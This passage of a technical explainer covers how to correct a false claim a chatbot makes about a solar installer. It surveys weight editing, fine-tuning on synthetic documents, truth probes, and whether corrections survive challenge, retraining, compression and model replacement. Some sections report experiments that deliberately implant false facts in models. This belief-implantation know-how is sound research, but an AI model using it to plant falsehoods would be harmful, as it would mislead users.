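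Weight edits are weak here partly because of where they are made in the model. ROME changes a middle layer, where the edit acts on the company's name. The question "When did the installer that fitted the library's panels start?" doesn't contain that name, and by the time the model has identified the company, its computation has passed the edited layer. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that in such questions the model retrieves facts about the unnamed subject in deeper layers, which the edit has not changed.

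A tester can find the failing step by asking about each step separately, as *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) does for two-step questions. Suppose the model correctly answers who fitted the library's panels and gives 2014 when asked about Alder Valley Solar by name, but answers 2009 to the combined question. The correction then works on its own but fails when a question also requires another fact.

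### The reversal curse and inference from the prompt

Training often teaches a model a fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) designed the celebrity test described earlier and found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the right name was no more probable than a random word.

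For a perfectly consistent reasoner, the two directions would be linked by Bayes' rule:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(B\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

By Bayes' rule, if *P*(*A*) and *P*(*B*) stay the same, raising *P*(*B* | *A*) must also raise *P*(*A* | *B*). Next-token training adjusts the probability of each word given the words before it and doesn't enforce this link.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because so many facts appear only rarely in the training text. They train on each text a second time in reverse order, keeping names intact, so "Alder Valley Solar was founded in 2014" would become "2014 in founded was Alder Valley Solar". An operator with one fact to teach can instead use the reversed questions described earlier.

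The reversal curse also affects how a model learns a falsehood. If it learned from the sentence "The attorney general sued Alder Valley Solar", it may name the company when asked whom the attorney general sued, but not mention a lawsuit when asked about the company. A correction that covers only questions about the company would then miss the question that produces the claim. The operator should ask in both directions before writing the correction, since the falsehood may appear in only one.

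The gap between training and prompting also appears in other inferences. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp. After fine-tuning on the pairs, the model drew the right conclusions somewhat more often than chance. It did much better when the pairs were in its prompt instead.

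The difference was smaller in a more realistic test with articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, all with invented names. Fine-tuning alone sometimes taught the model reversed facts, probably because it could also work out the answer from related facts in the articles. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better overall, but it hardly helped when they said only which larger category something belonged to. The experiments used only Gemini models, and Lampinen and colleagues note that the nonsense words may have affected the results.

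These findings suggest that a notice in the system prompt or a retrieval patch works better than fine-tuning on the same sentence when a correction has many consequences. A retrieval patch only works if it is retrieved into the prompt, which is less likely when a request doesn't name the company. An operator that has to change the weights can train on inferences the model draws from the notice, as described earlier, after removing any that the notice doesn't support, such as "the company is therefore safe to hire".

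### Changed answers and unchanged decisions

Training a model on documents can change its answers about their subject without changing its behaviour on other tasks. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, compares training on synthetic documents with training on conversations. Documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed the model's sentiment on directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour on other tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did carry over to a separate test of gender bias, although the effect on other questions weakened as their subjects became more distant.

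Facts and political views differ in more ways than the format of the training text, so this comparison doesn't show that conversations are the better format for a correction. Slocum's models did use implanted facts in some rough numerical estimates, as the next section describes. But the result suggests that a model may say no lawsuit is on record and still leave the company off a shortlist of trustworthy installers.

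Small experiments with Llama 3 models also gave mixed results. They used classifiers on a model's internal state to estimate how true the model treats a statement as being. After training on documents about a false fact, related beliefs in a 3-billion-parameter model generally moved in the expected direction, but some unrelated beliefs moved too. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but related beliefs also hardly moved for two of the three false facts.

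Whether a correction is more likely to spread too far or not far enough may depend on the method used. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared AlphaEdit, an editing method, with ReLearn, an "unlearning" method that trains a model to lose particular information, on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. Editing tended to spread too far and alter related knowledge, especially when the edited fact was broad, such as what the DNA double helix is. Unlearning mostly spread too little, so the model lost the target fact but kept others that depended on it.

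In theory, unlearning resembles a retraction because it aims for a neutral answer. Retracting a claim by unlearning would therefore require especially careful tests of the answers that must change, while replacing one by editing would require especially careful tests of the answers that must stay the same. The evidence for retractions is indirect, though, because Luo and colleagues trained the unlearning method to replace the old fact with a new one rather than simply remove it.

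### What logic leaves undecided

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that researchers often can't say what a corrected model should believe. Philosophers have studied the same problem for decades as belief revision, or how a rational person should change their beliefs given new information. Logic requires the resulting beliefs to be consistent, but there is usually more than one way to make them so.

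Suppose a model has learned that the attorney general sued exactly one solar installer in 2023 and that it was Alder Valley Solar. After the retraction, it could infer that the attorney general sued a different installer or none, and both are consistent with the correction. A substitution can leave the same ambiguity. If the model has also learned that the founder graduated in 2007 and started the company two years later, changing the founding year to 2014 requires changing either the graduation year or the two-year gap.

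Under one classical theory, people should give up the beliefs that explain and inform least, but no method of choosing those beliefs is generally accepted. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which could mean that both are American, both are Canadian or both are something else. They point out that denials often leave many possibilities open, so a retraction is usually harder to specify than a substitution. The notice in the system prompt reduces this uncertainty by explaining that the trade blog confused two firms.

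Many consequences are also only probable. Let *L* mean that the lawsuit happened and *R* that the company is reliable. Then

$$P(R)=P(R\mid L)\,P(L)+P(R\mid \text{not }L)\,P(\text{not }L)$$

Suppose a model gives *L* a probability of 0.9. It puts the company's chance of being reliable at 0.3 if the lawsuit is real and 0.8 if it is not, so its overall estimate is 0.35. A complete retraction sets *P*(*L*) to zero and raises the estimate to 0.8. Another model that puts the chance at 0.6 without the lawsuit should end at 0.6. Both responses are correct, because the correction provides no information about how reliable a company without a lawsuit is. A test that required a particular answer to "Is it safe to sign?" would therefore also test the model's other beliefs.

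Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right probabilities, so that they had a definite standard for judging edits. They trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on text about people's education, jobs and other details. In this world, a person's place of study made certain jobs more likely. They then edited the model to change facts such as where a person studied. The model gave the new fact correctly in every case, but when that fact should also have changed the most probable answer to a related question, such as the person's job, it answered correctly only 1% of the time. They tested only one editing method, a form of LoRA fine-tuning, and a larger model might reason better.

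### Fixing the required consequences in advance

An operator doesn't need a general theory of belief revision to correct a claim about one company. It can decide before testing which consequences it will require:

1. Write down the correction and the verified facts that go with it, such as the company's registration record and the attorney general's actual lawsuits in 2023.
2. Put an answer in the "must change" group only if it follows from those facts, and note the reasoning. "12 years old in December 2026" follows from the founding year and the date.
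3. Put an answer in the "must stay" group if there is independent evidence for it and the correction doesn't affect it.
4. Leave everything else open, but list the false statements that no answer may rely on.
5. Have a second person sort the questions independently, and move any they disagree about to the open group unless a further record settles the matter.

The operator should finalize the list before seeing the corrected model's answers. Otherwise, a tester may be tempted to reclassify a failed question as open.

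The tester should also check that the model can do the other steps. If it doesn't know who won the World Cup in 2014, a wrong answer to the World Cup question doesn't show whether it has the founding year right. The filter that Cohen and colleagues used drops such questions, but users still see the model's answers to them, so it is better to report the results both with and without them.

A fixed list covers only the consequences that somebody thought of. Real user questions can supply some of the others, particularly requests to compare or recommend installers. The operator can also use open questions to test for lingering effects, by giving the model a short profile of Alder Valley Solar, asking for a rating 100 times, and then repeating this with an invented name in the same profile. A clearly lower average for the real name may mean that the false claim still affects the ratings, even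 if no answer mentions the lawsuit. The difference could also come from a true fact about the company or the sound of its name, so the operator should run the same comparison before the correction and check afterward whether the gap has narrowed.

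## Whether the correction survives challenge, conflicting sources and later updates

A correction that passed every test on the day it was made can still fail if a customer who has read the trade blog insists that the attorney general did sue Alder Valley Solar, or if a search turns up a new page that reports the lawsuit. It can also fail if the operator later retrains, compresses or replaces the model.

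### Challenging an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how well an implanted fact withstands pressure. They measured "belief depth", the degree to which a model treats an implanted fact like one it learned in its original training. A deeply held fact affects related tasks, survives challenges, and looks like a true statement in the model's internal state. They tested 24 false facts in four classes.

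| Class | Facts | Example (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Honeybees defending their colony can fly faster than 80 miles an hour |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of 3 or 4 |
| Event before the training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ended | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

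The researchers implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: prompting, weight editing and synthetic-document fine-tuning. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they split each false story into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit.

Some of the tests didn't mention the implanted fact. For example, models given the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven. They also had to make Fermi estimates (rough calculations from several assumptions) of quantities such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Prompted and fine-tuned models usually used the false fact, but the AlphaEdit models mostly didn't. When nobody questioned the fact, a good prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning.

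The prompt did much worse under challenge. In one test, the model was told it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, it had to find the error in a text that repeated the false fact. In a third, Claude argued against the fact for four turns. Only the fine-tuned models mostly kept to their facts, and even they gave up some of the egregious ones. In the real Kansas vote, 59% of voters rejected the amendment. When told it had learned something false, the fine-tuned model still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models gave the real result.

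Testing with only one kind of challenge can miss what another would reveal. The model that had learned a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Sutradhar and Roger also found that training on a single fact resists push-back better than a prompt does, even when the model has been specially trained to accept prompted facts. They trained one model on documents about 10,000 different facts, each with its fact in the prompt. Its belief rate on simple questions about new facts rose from 0.09 to 0.86, but it still abandoned prompted facts under push-back more often than models trained on a single fact did. Further training with reinforcement learning narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

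AlphaEdit's poor results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that ROME and MEMIT corrections survived ten rounds of contradiction on two of three models, but the tests differed. Huang and colleagues' tester only repeated that the answer was wrong, whereas Claude gave reasons when it challenged the AlphaEdit edits. Huang and colleagues also corrected real errors with single facts, while Slocum and colleagues inserted long false stories, which they had to break into fragments that were hard to keep both short and clear. The ROME edits by Cao and colleagues, which failed by the third turn, also inserted false facts. Correcting a founding year to the true one is closer to what Huang and colleagues tested, so a weight edit may hold better for it than AlphaEdit did for the false stories.

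Longer reasoning had little effect on facts implanted by fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues implanted six such facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions and question its own knowledge. The model switched between the true and false claims partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. When it switched, it usually moved toward the truth if the implanted fact was egregiously false and toward the falsehood if it was plausible. By contrast, the weight-edited reasoning models described earlier sometimes returned to the old answer while reasoning. Slocum and colleagues caution that current models may not have been trained to question their beliefs, so future models could behave differently.

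### What truth probes can show

A model may say "2014" while something in its internal state still marks 2009 as the true year. A truth probe is a small classifier that looks for such a mark. It takes the list of numbers *z* that one layer produces at the end of a statement and computes

$$P(\text{true}\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that known true statements score close to 1 and known false ones close to 0. The researcher then applies the probe to the implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues reason that if the probe still labels the fact false, the model may still encode the truth even though its answers don't reflect it.

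The ordinary probe was trained on 200 true and false statements about general subjects. An implanted fact passed if the probe labelled it true and the original fact false. Facts implanted by either prompting or fine-tuning usually passed, except the most egregious ones. But the prompted models gave up many of the same facts when challenged, so passing an ordinary probe is weak evidence that a correction will last.

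The adversarial probe was a harder test. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 unchanged topics. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, labelling every statement by the real facts, and tested it on the remaining one. Because the training data included other implanted falsehoods labelled false, the probe could learn any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. It identified most of the false facts but could not distinguish some plausible ones from real knowledge. It missed every false fact about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

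The model may fully accept a fact that fails this test. The probe seems to have relied partly on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. Probes also require access to the model's internal state, which a company that rents a model doesn't have. An operator with access can use a probe in addition to questioning the model, but not as a replacement. If the probe still labels "founded in 2009" as true, the operator has reason to test the correction harder.

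### Whether a true correction should hold better

These experiments don't show whether true corrections last longer than implanted falsehoods, because the 20 true facts served only as controls for the probe. Any conclusion about true corrections is therefore an inference.

The main reason for optimism is that Claude was arguing for the truth in the debates and could appeal to other things the model knew. A user who insists that Alder Valley Solar started in 2009 has much less to appeal to, because few other facts in the model's weights depend on the year. The results by class are also encouraging, since the facts that conflicted least with existing knowledge generally held best.

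The main reason for doubt is that a model can't distinguish an entrenched falsehood from a truth using only what it has learned. The instruction to answer from common sense brought back the real Kansas result because the model had learned that result first. If a model learned 2009 from hundreds of web pages, the same instruction could bring back 2009. A true correction to a widely repeated error may therefore behave much like an implanted false event, holding after thorough fine-tuning but failing when it is only in the prompt.

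A corrected model should still change its answer when the facts change. If the attorney general does sue the company in 2027, the model should accept a court record of the case.

### When a search result contradicts the correction

Fine-tuned facts were much less robust to documents than to arguments. When Slocum and colleagues gave their models a simulated search task whose result described the truth in detail, belief in the implanted facts fell sharply. The unmodified model accepted a false search result to a similar degree, so the models were deferring to the document rather than recalling the truth.

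The account had the least effect in the system prompt, more when a user presented it with confidence, and the most when it came from a web search. Pointing out that the implanted fact contradicted other facts had little effect, because the models usually reconciled them.

An operator that corrects the weights therefore also has to repair its search results, and shouldn't assume that adding a notice to the prompt will compensate for uncorrected ones. When Slocum and colleagues gave fine-tuned models a system prompt supporting the fact they had been trained on, the models' belief in it did not reliably increase, and for egregious facts it fell.

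### Why the old answer can return after a weight edit

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when certain text comes before the question. In their tests, that text cued the old answer in one of three ways.

On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit changed the answer to every plain question. The most effective kind of added text brought back the old answer in 72.5% of cases, compared with 55.0% for ROME and 52.8% for MEMIT. The least effective kind brought it back in 34% to 39% of cases for all three methods. Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that had already shown the problem, so these rates don't measure how often users would see the old answer.

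To find the cause, they ran the edited model with and without the added text and swapped internal states between the two runs, one layer at a time. Two positions mattered. The added text weakened the new answer at the end of the subject's name, in the earlier layers, but the new answer still ranked above the old one. The old answer overtook it at the end of the question, in the later layers. Attention in some of those later layers added information about the old answer, while the feed-forward networks reduced it.

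Attention in each layer consists of several parts, called heads, that work in parallel. Xie and colleagues traced the effect to particular heads by breaking down each head's output matrix:

$$W_O=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The vectors *u*ᵢ are the directions in which the head can change the model's state, and σᵢ is the strength of each. In some heads, a combination of a few of these directions represented the old answer. ROME and MEMIT don't change attention heads, so these heads can still supply the old year if something in the conversation activates them.

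The same heads and directions played a similar role in models trained to forget information, so the finding is also relevant to retractions. A model that no longer mentions the lawsuit unprompted may still describe it once a user brings it up. The operator should therefore test conversations in which the old claim has already appeared, either in a user's message or on a retrieved page. Gu and colleagues' finding that a passage supporting the old answer could reverse an edit is another reason to do this.

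### Further training

Operators often fine-tune a model after correcting it, to improve its tone or teach it a new task. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested whether weight edits survive this, using 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of training. The later training used questions on common sense or general knowledge, for purposes unrelated to the edits. The table shows the percentage of edits that worked in some of their tests with 100 edits from the ZsRE dataset.

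| Model and method | Before further training | After LoRA training | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

Training all the weights did almost no harm to the edits in GPT-J but destroyed most of them in Llama 2, so an operator can't predict how well edits will survive from the type of training alone. AlphaEdit's edits generally survived less well than MEMIT's. With 1,000 edits to Llama 2, LoRA training reduced AlphaEdit's success rate from 93.2% to 50.5%. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be because AlphaEdit stores new facts in little-used directions, which later training can overwrite without affecting its own training loss.

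Freezing the edited layers doesn't protect the edits. Training only the other layers removed even more edits than training all layers, probably because the edited layers then receive different inputs and pass their outputs to changed layers.

The losses also depended on the scoring. With 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, LoRA training lowered the score by 30.1 points on ZsRE but only 4.8 points on CounterFact, which has the more lenient scoring rule. All these models are old, and every test used at least 100 edits, so a single edit to a current model could last longer.

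*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) compared edited facts with facts that GPT-2 XL already knew. After four kinds of further training, the model retained fewer of the edited facts, while its original knowledge remained fairly stable. If the model originally learned 2009 and an edit changed it to 2014, later training is therefore more likely to remove the correction than the error.

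These two studies tested weight edits, and their results may not apply to a correction taught with thousands of documents. Such a correction probably lasts longer, since it resists challenge better, but that is a guess. The operator can reduce the risk that later training undoes the correction by adding some of the original correction examples to every later training set. For a weight edit, the operator can finish the further training before applying the edit.

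### Compression and merging

To make a model cheaper to run, operators often compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. In its simplest form, the software replaces each weight *w* with the nearest multiple of a step size *s*:

$$\hat w=s\cdot\text{round}(w/s)$$

Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1, and an edit changes one of them from 0.50 to 0.52. With 8 bits there are 256 possible values, about 0.008 apart, so the old and new weights round to 0.502 and 0.518 and most of the change survives. With 4 bits there are 16 values, about 0.13 apart, so both round to 0.53 and the change is lost. Real 4-bit methods use finer steps for small groups of weights, and an edit changes many weights, so some of the changes survive.

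*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) provides the closest evidence on whether a retraction survives compression, and the measured losses are small. Its method, which makes a model forget chosen information, scored 0.770 on a standard forgetting test at 16 bits. When the researchers compressed the finished model to 8 bits, it scored 0.762. Applying the method after compression worked slightly better at 8 bits, scoring 0.764, but the score fell to 0.751 at 4 bits.

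*LadderEdit* (2026) stored 2,000 substitution edits to Llama 3 8B as separate adapters. Compressing the adapters from 16 to 8 bits lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.93. But a separate adapter has its own quantization step size, so this result doesn't show what happens when a small edit is compressed as part of a large weight matrix. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) tested recall of ordinary facts at 4 and 8 bits. Compression usually made recall somewhat worse, especially in smaller models, but occasionally improved it. An operator should therefore test the compressed model that users will get, even if the uncompressed one has passed.

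Merging combines the weights of two or more models. *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (2025) uses it to repair the damage that fine-tuning on new facts does to general abilities. The method adds back only part of the change:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

It also keeps only the largest changes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The study reports that the merged model keeps the new knowledge and recovers its general abilities. But a λ of 0.5 halves the change that encodes the founding year. If an operator merges a corrected model with one that still outputs 2009, the merged model could output either year.

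### A new model trained on the same web pages

The operator will eventually replace the model. If the new model has learned from the same web pages, it may give 2009 again, and a weight edit computed for the old model won't fix it.

There is a partial exception when both versions come from the same pre-trained model. In grafting, a method from Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, the developer trains a correction on the base model, before the further training that turns it into a chatbot. The developer then adds the resulting change Δ to the finished version:

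$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{post}}+\Delta$$

Developers can add the same Δ to any later version built on that base. In a test with five false claims on Qwen3-14B, grafting scored 82 out of 100 for implanting the claims, compared with 93 for training the finished model directly, but did less damage to other behaviour. Grafting can't carry a correction to a new base model, whose weights come from a separate training run.

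A system prompt and a set of correction records survive the change because they are only text. Suppose the new model gives 2009 in 70% of answers. With the correction record in place, and the same rates as before for retrieving it and following it, the recurrence rate is

$$R=0.7\,(1-0.9\times 0.98)\approx 0.08$$

If the operator had relied on a weight edit to the old model, the rate would be 70%. But the new model may follow the notice or the record less often, so even a correction that survives the change of model needs new tests.

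An operator that made the correction by training should keep the training documents so that it can reuse them on the next model. It can also try to correct the public pages that model will learn from, which may include pages where users have posted the old chatbot's answers.

News coverage of the dispute could make this worse. An article headlined "Chatbot invented lawsuit against Alder Valley Solar" is accurate but may describe the invented lawsuit at length. Mayne and colleagues found that training a model on documents that describe a claim in detail and label it false can still teach it the claim. It is unknown whether this happens with a few news articles among billions of other documents, but a search system can retrieve the articles immediately.

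### When to test again

| Event | Why the claim may return | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or base version | Its weights may contain the same falsehood, and it may follow notices differently | Everything, first without the correction and then with it |
| Changed system prompt | The notice may be missing or conflict with a new instruction | Direct questions, false premises, late turns in a conversation, unprompted mentions |
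| Further fine-tuning or merging | The change in the weights may have weakened | Rewordings, consequences and challenges, with search off |
| Compression or new hardware | Rounding may favour the old answer | The original questions, repeated many times |
| New search index or embedding model | The system may miss the correction record or fetch an old page | Whether each wording retrieves the record, and questions about similar names |
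| Fresh press coverage | New pages may repeat the claim, even to deny it | Questions with search on, and the pages that the system cites |
| A real change in the facts | The correction itself may be out of date | The correction text, and then every question that depends on it |

The operator should save the original questions, the model's answers and the pages it cited, to compare with each new run. If the new version fails, the operator can switch off one layer at a time, as in the first diagnosis, to find where the false claim came from.

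A company that rents its model may not hear about every change the provider makes. It can ask for a version that won't change, where one is available, and regularly test the model with a short set of questions. It can also set an alert for new pages that mention both Alder Valley Solar and a lawsuit, since these can appear without any change to the system.

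## What else changes when one claim is corrected

A correction can hold and still make the system worse. For example, the chatbot may now give the right founding year for Alder Valley Solar but the wrong one for Alder Valley Roofing. The operator can find such regressions more easily by sorting them by how closely they relate to the target claim.

The regressions closest to the corrected claim involve the same subject. Suppose a supplier really did sue Alder Valley Solar over an unpaid bill in 2021. A model that has learned to deny the attorney general's lawsuit may now deny the supplier's too. More distant regressions involve similar subjects, such as other solar firms. The model may also raise the topic unasked, for example by mentioning lawsuits in an ordinary company profile. The most distant regressions affect general abilities, such as arithmetic or following instructions.

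### Single edits that wrecked a model

Huang and colleagues found in tests that weight edits often damage a model's other answers about the same subject. In early 2024, researchers found that a single edit could also destroy a model's general abilities.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied each edit in the CounterFact dataset to a fresh copy of the model. After each edit they measured perplexity, which shows how improbable the model finds ordinary text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

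$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(a_k\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})\right)$$

The unedited Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of about 37, which means it is as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 37 equally likely ones. A single ROME edit can raise a model's perplexity above 1,000, the threshold used to define a collapse. Out of about 21,900 single edits to each model, this happened 77 times in GPT-2 XL, 85 times in GPT-J and 21 times in Llama 2 7B. The worst edit to Llama 2 raised its perplexity to 7,751 and lowered its score on a test of physical common sense from 78% to 51%, where guessing would give 50%.

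Collapses affected fewer than four edits in a thousand, so they hardly changed the averages in earlier studies. The locality score could also miss them. One edit to GPT-2 XL, which changed the maker of Apple's product Motion to Microsoft, got a perfect locality score even though it raised perplexity from 68 to 6,275. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, scored zero on locality but left perplexity unchanged.

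The same group found the cause later that year. According to Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, ROME's software didn't follow its own formula. The formula divides the change to the weights by (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*, where both keys should be the average over texts with different beginnings. The software used that average, *k̄*, in the first place but the key of the bare name, *k*ᵤ, in the second:

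$$\text{denominator}=(C^{-1}\bar k)^{\top}k_u$$

The two keys are usually similar. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they differ sharply when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, probably in part because the first token has no text before it. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in the collapse cases and 9.60 in normal ones, so the change to the weights was hundreds of times larger in the collapse cases.

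Llama 2 places a special marker before every text, so the subject never comes first. All 21 of its collapses involved names ending in a period, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and the researchers could not explain them. The same edits did no comparable damage to four other models, including Llama 3 8B. An operator using the original ROME software on Llama 2 should be wary of editing "Alder Valley Solar Inc.", because that name also ends in a period.

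The repair is to use the average key in both places. In Llama 2's collapse cases, this lowered the highest perplexity from 10,575 to 33.2, the same as before editing. But the model then gave the new answer in only 19% of cases, compared with 5% for GPT-2 XL and 31% for GPT-J. Putting random text before the question raised these rates to between 91% and 100%, although the models gave the new answer to reworded questions in at most a third of cases. Chat products usually put a system prompt before the question anyway, so the need for added text matters less there.

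The fault is easy to reproduce. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring edits, one ROME edit that placed China in Antarctica raised a model's perplexity 50-fold. An edit about Germany did not, because the country's name came later in the prompt. An operator can screen for harmful edits in advance, since *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that they make unusually large changes to the weights. Measuring perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences after the edit is a second check that takes little compute.

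Neither check shows whether the model now gets a competitor's head office wrong. The geometric account of edit damage described earlier predicts harm to unrelated answers but not which ones, so finding these errors requires asking the model factual questions. *WikiBigEdit* (ICML 2025), a benchmark, is a useful example of how to collect such questions. It takes its edits from periodic changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, and combines them with locality checks, rewordings and questions that need several steps. An operator could take unchanged facts about other companies from the same database and ask the model about them before and after the correction.

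### How new facts disturb similar ones

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it forget facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 questions that it could already answer reliably and 8,000 that it could not. Its accuracy on other facts that it had known reliably before training reached 93% while it was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy ended at 96%, so the damage came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

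A second experiment, by Kaplan and colleagues, showed that how much a model forgets depends on the names in the new facts. They taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million such facts, the model's accuracy on facts it had known had fallen by 39 percentage points with the city-like names and by at most four with the codes.

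The damage also increased with similarity. With 10,000 facts, the loss was 10.3 points for the city-like names and 2.1 for the codes. Replacing one part of each city-like name with a piece of a code reduced the loss to 7.2 points, and replacing two parts reduced it to 3.8.

The explanation of Kaplan and colleagues uses the picture of keys and values from weight editing. Let *k*ⱼ be the key of the new subject, *k*ₕ the key of a subject the model already knows, and *a* the new answer. One training step then changes the score of answer *y* for the known subject by about

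$$\delta_y=\eta\,\big[u_y\cdot(u_a-\bar u)\big]\,(k_j\cdot k_h)$$

Here η is the learning rate, *u*ᵧ and *u*ₐ are the directions that represent the two answers in the model's output, and *ū* is the average of all such directions under the model's current predictions. The bracket measures how strongly the step favours answer *y*, and the last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two subjects' keys overlap. Replacing Bergadena with a random code gives an equally strong push, but the code's key overlaps little with Milan's, so the answer for Milan changes less.

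In this account, a stored fact is also easier to lose if its answer scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. The founding years of small solar installers are vulnerable for both reasons, since the companies have similar names and the model probably learned the years only weakly.

Correcting one fact should cause far less total damage than occurred in these experiments, where models learned at least 1,000 facts at a time. But any damage should fall mainly on names like Alder Valley Roofing, which a general benchmark is unlikely to cover.

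Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the problem with self-distillation. They kept a frozen copy of the model from just before it learned the new facts, and added a penalty whenever the new model's predictions moved away from the copy's:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,P_{\text{new}})$$

Self-distillation cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well. Penalizing changes in the weights and using LoRA were both much less effective. Final accuracy on the known facts was 91% with self-distillation and between 78% and 84% with the other methods. Training only the attention layers also protected the known facts, but the model then learned just 1% of the new ones. That method may suit an operator that wants to change the chatbot's tone, but it can't be used to correct a fact such as a founding year.

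### Side effects of synthetic documents

Training a model on synthetic documents can weaken its ability to tell real things from invented ones. Nutter and colleagues call this side effect reality drift. To measure it, they ask the model whether a named thing is real or fictional, begin its answer with "It is", and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The separation score is the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for invented ones.

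Sutradhar and Roger ran this test on 25 models, each trained on documents about a single false fact. The average separation fell from 0.938 to 0.620. The models still gave "real" a high probability for things that exist, but its average probability for invented things, such as the mineral "orrenite", rose from 0.008 to 0.343. Scores on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics did not change measurably, so an operator relying on them would have missed the harm.

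Nutter and colleagues found wider damage when they trained Qwen3-14B on documents about five false claims. The table shows averages on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column measures how clear and consistent the model's preferences are.

| Model | Belief in the claims | General ability | Real vs. made-up | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Trained directly | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
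| Trained directly, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Stopping training early hardly helped, but grafting, which trains the base model and adds the resulting change to the finished model, avoided most of the damage. Only Nutter and colleagues found a loss of general ability, perhaps partly because they tested instruction following and tool use, which Sutradhar and Roger did not.

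The document tag in Slocum's recipe also reduces reality drift. In experiments that taught Qwen3-14B new behaviours through documents, the tag lowered the average probability the model assigned to made-up things being real from 58.8% to 27.7%. It also weakened the intended behaviours by an average of 12.8 points.

Reality drift is a particular concern for a retraction, because a model that becomes more likely to treat an invented company as real might do the same with an invented lawsuit. Neither study tested this. Both used training documents that described false facts or invented situations, so accurate documents about a real installer may do less harm.

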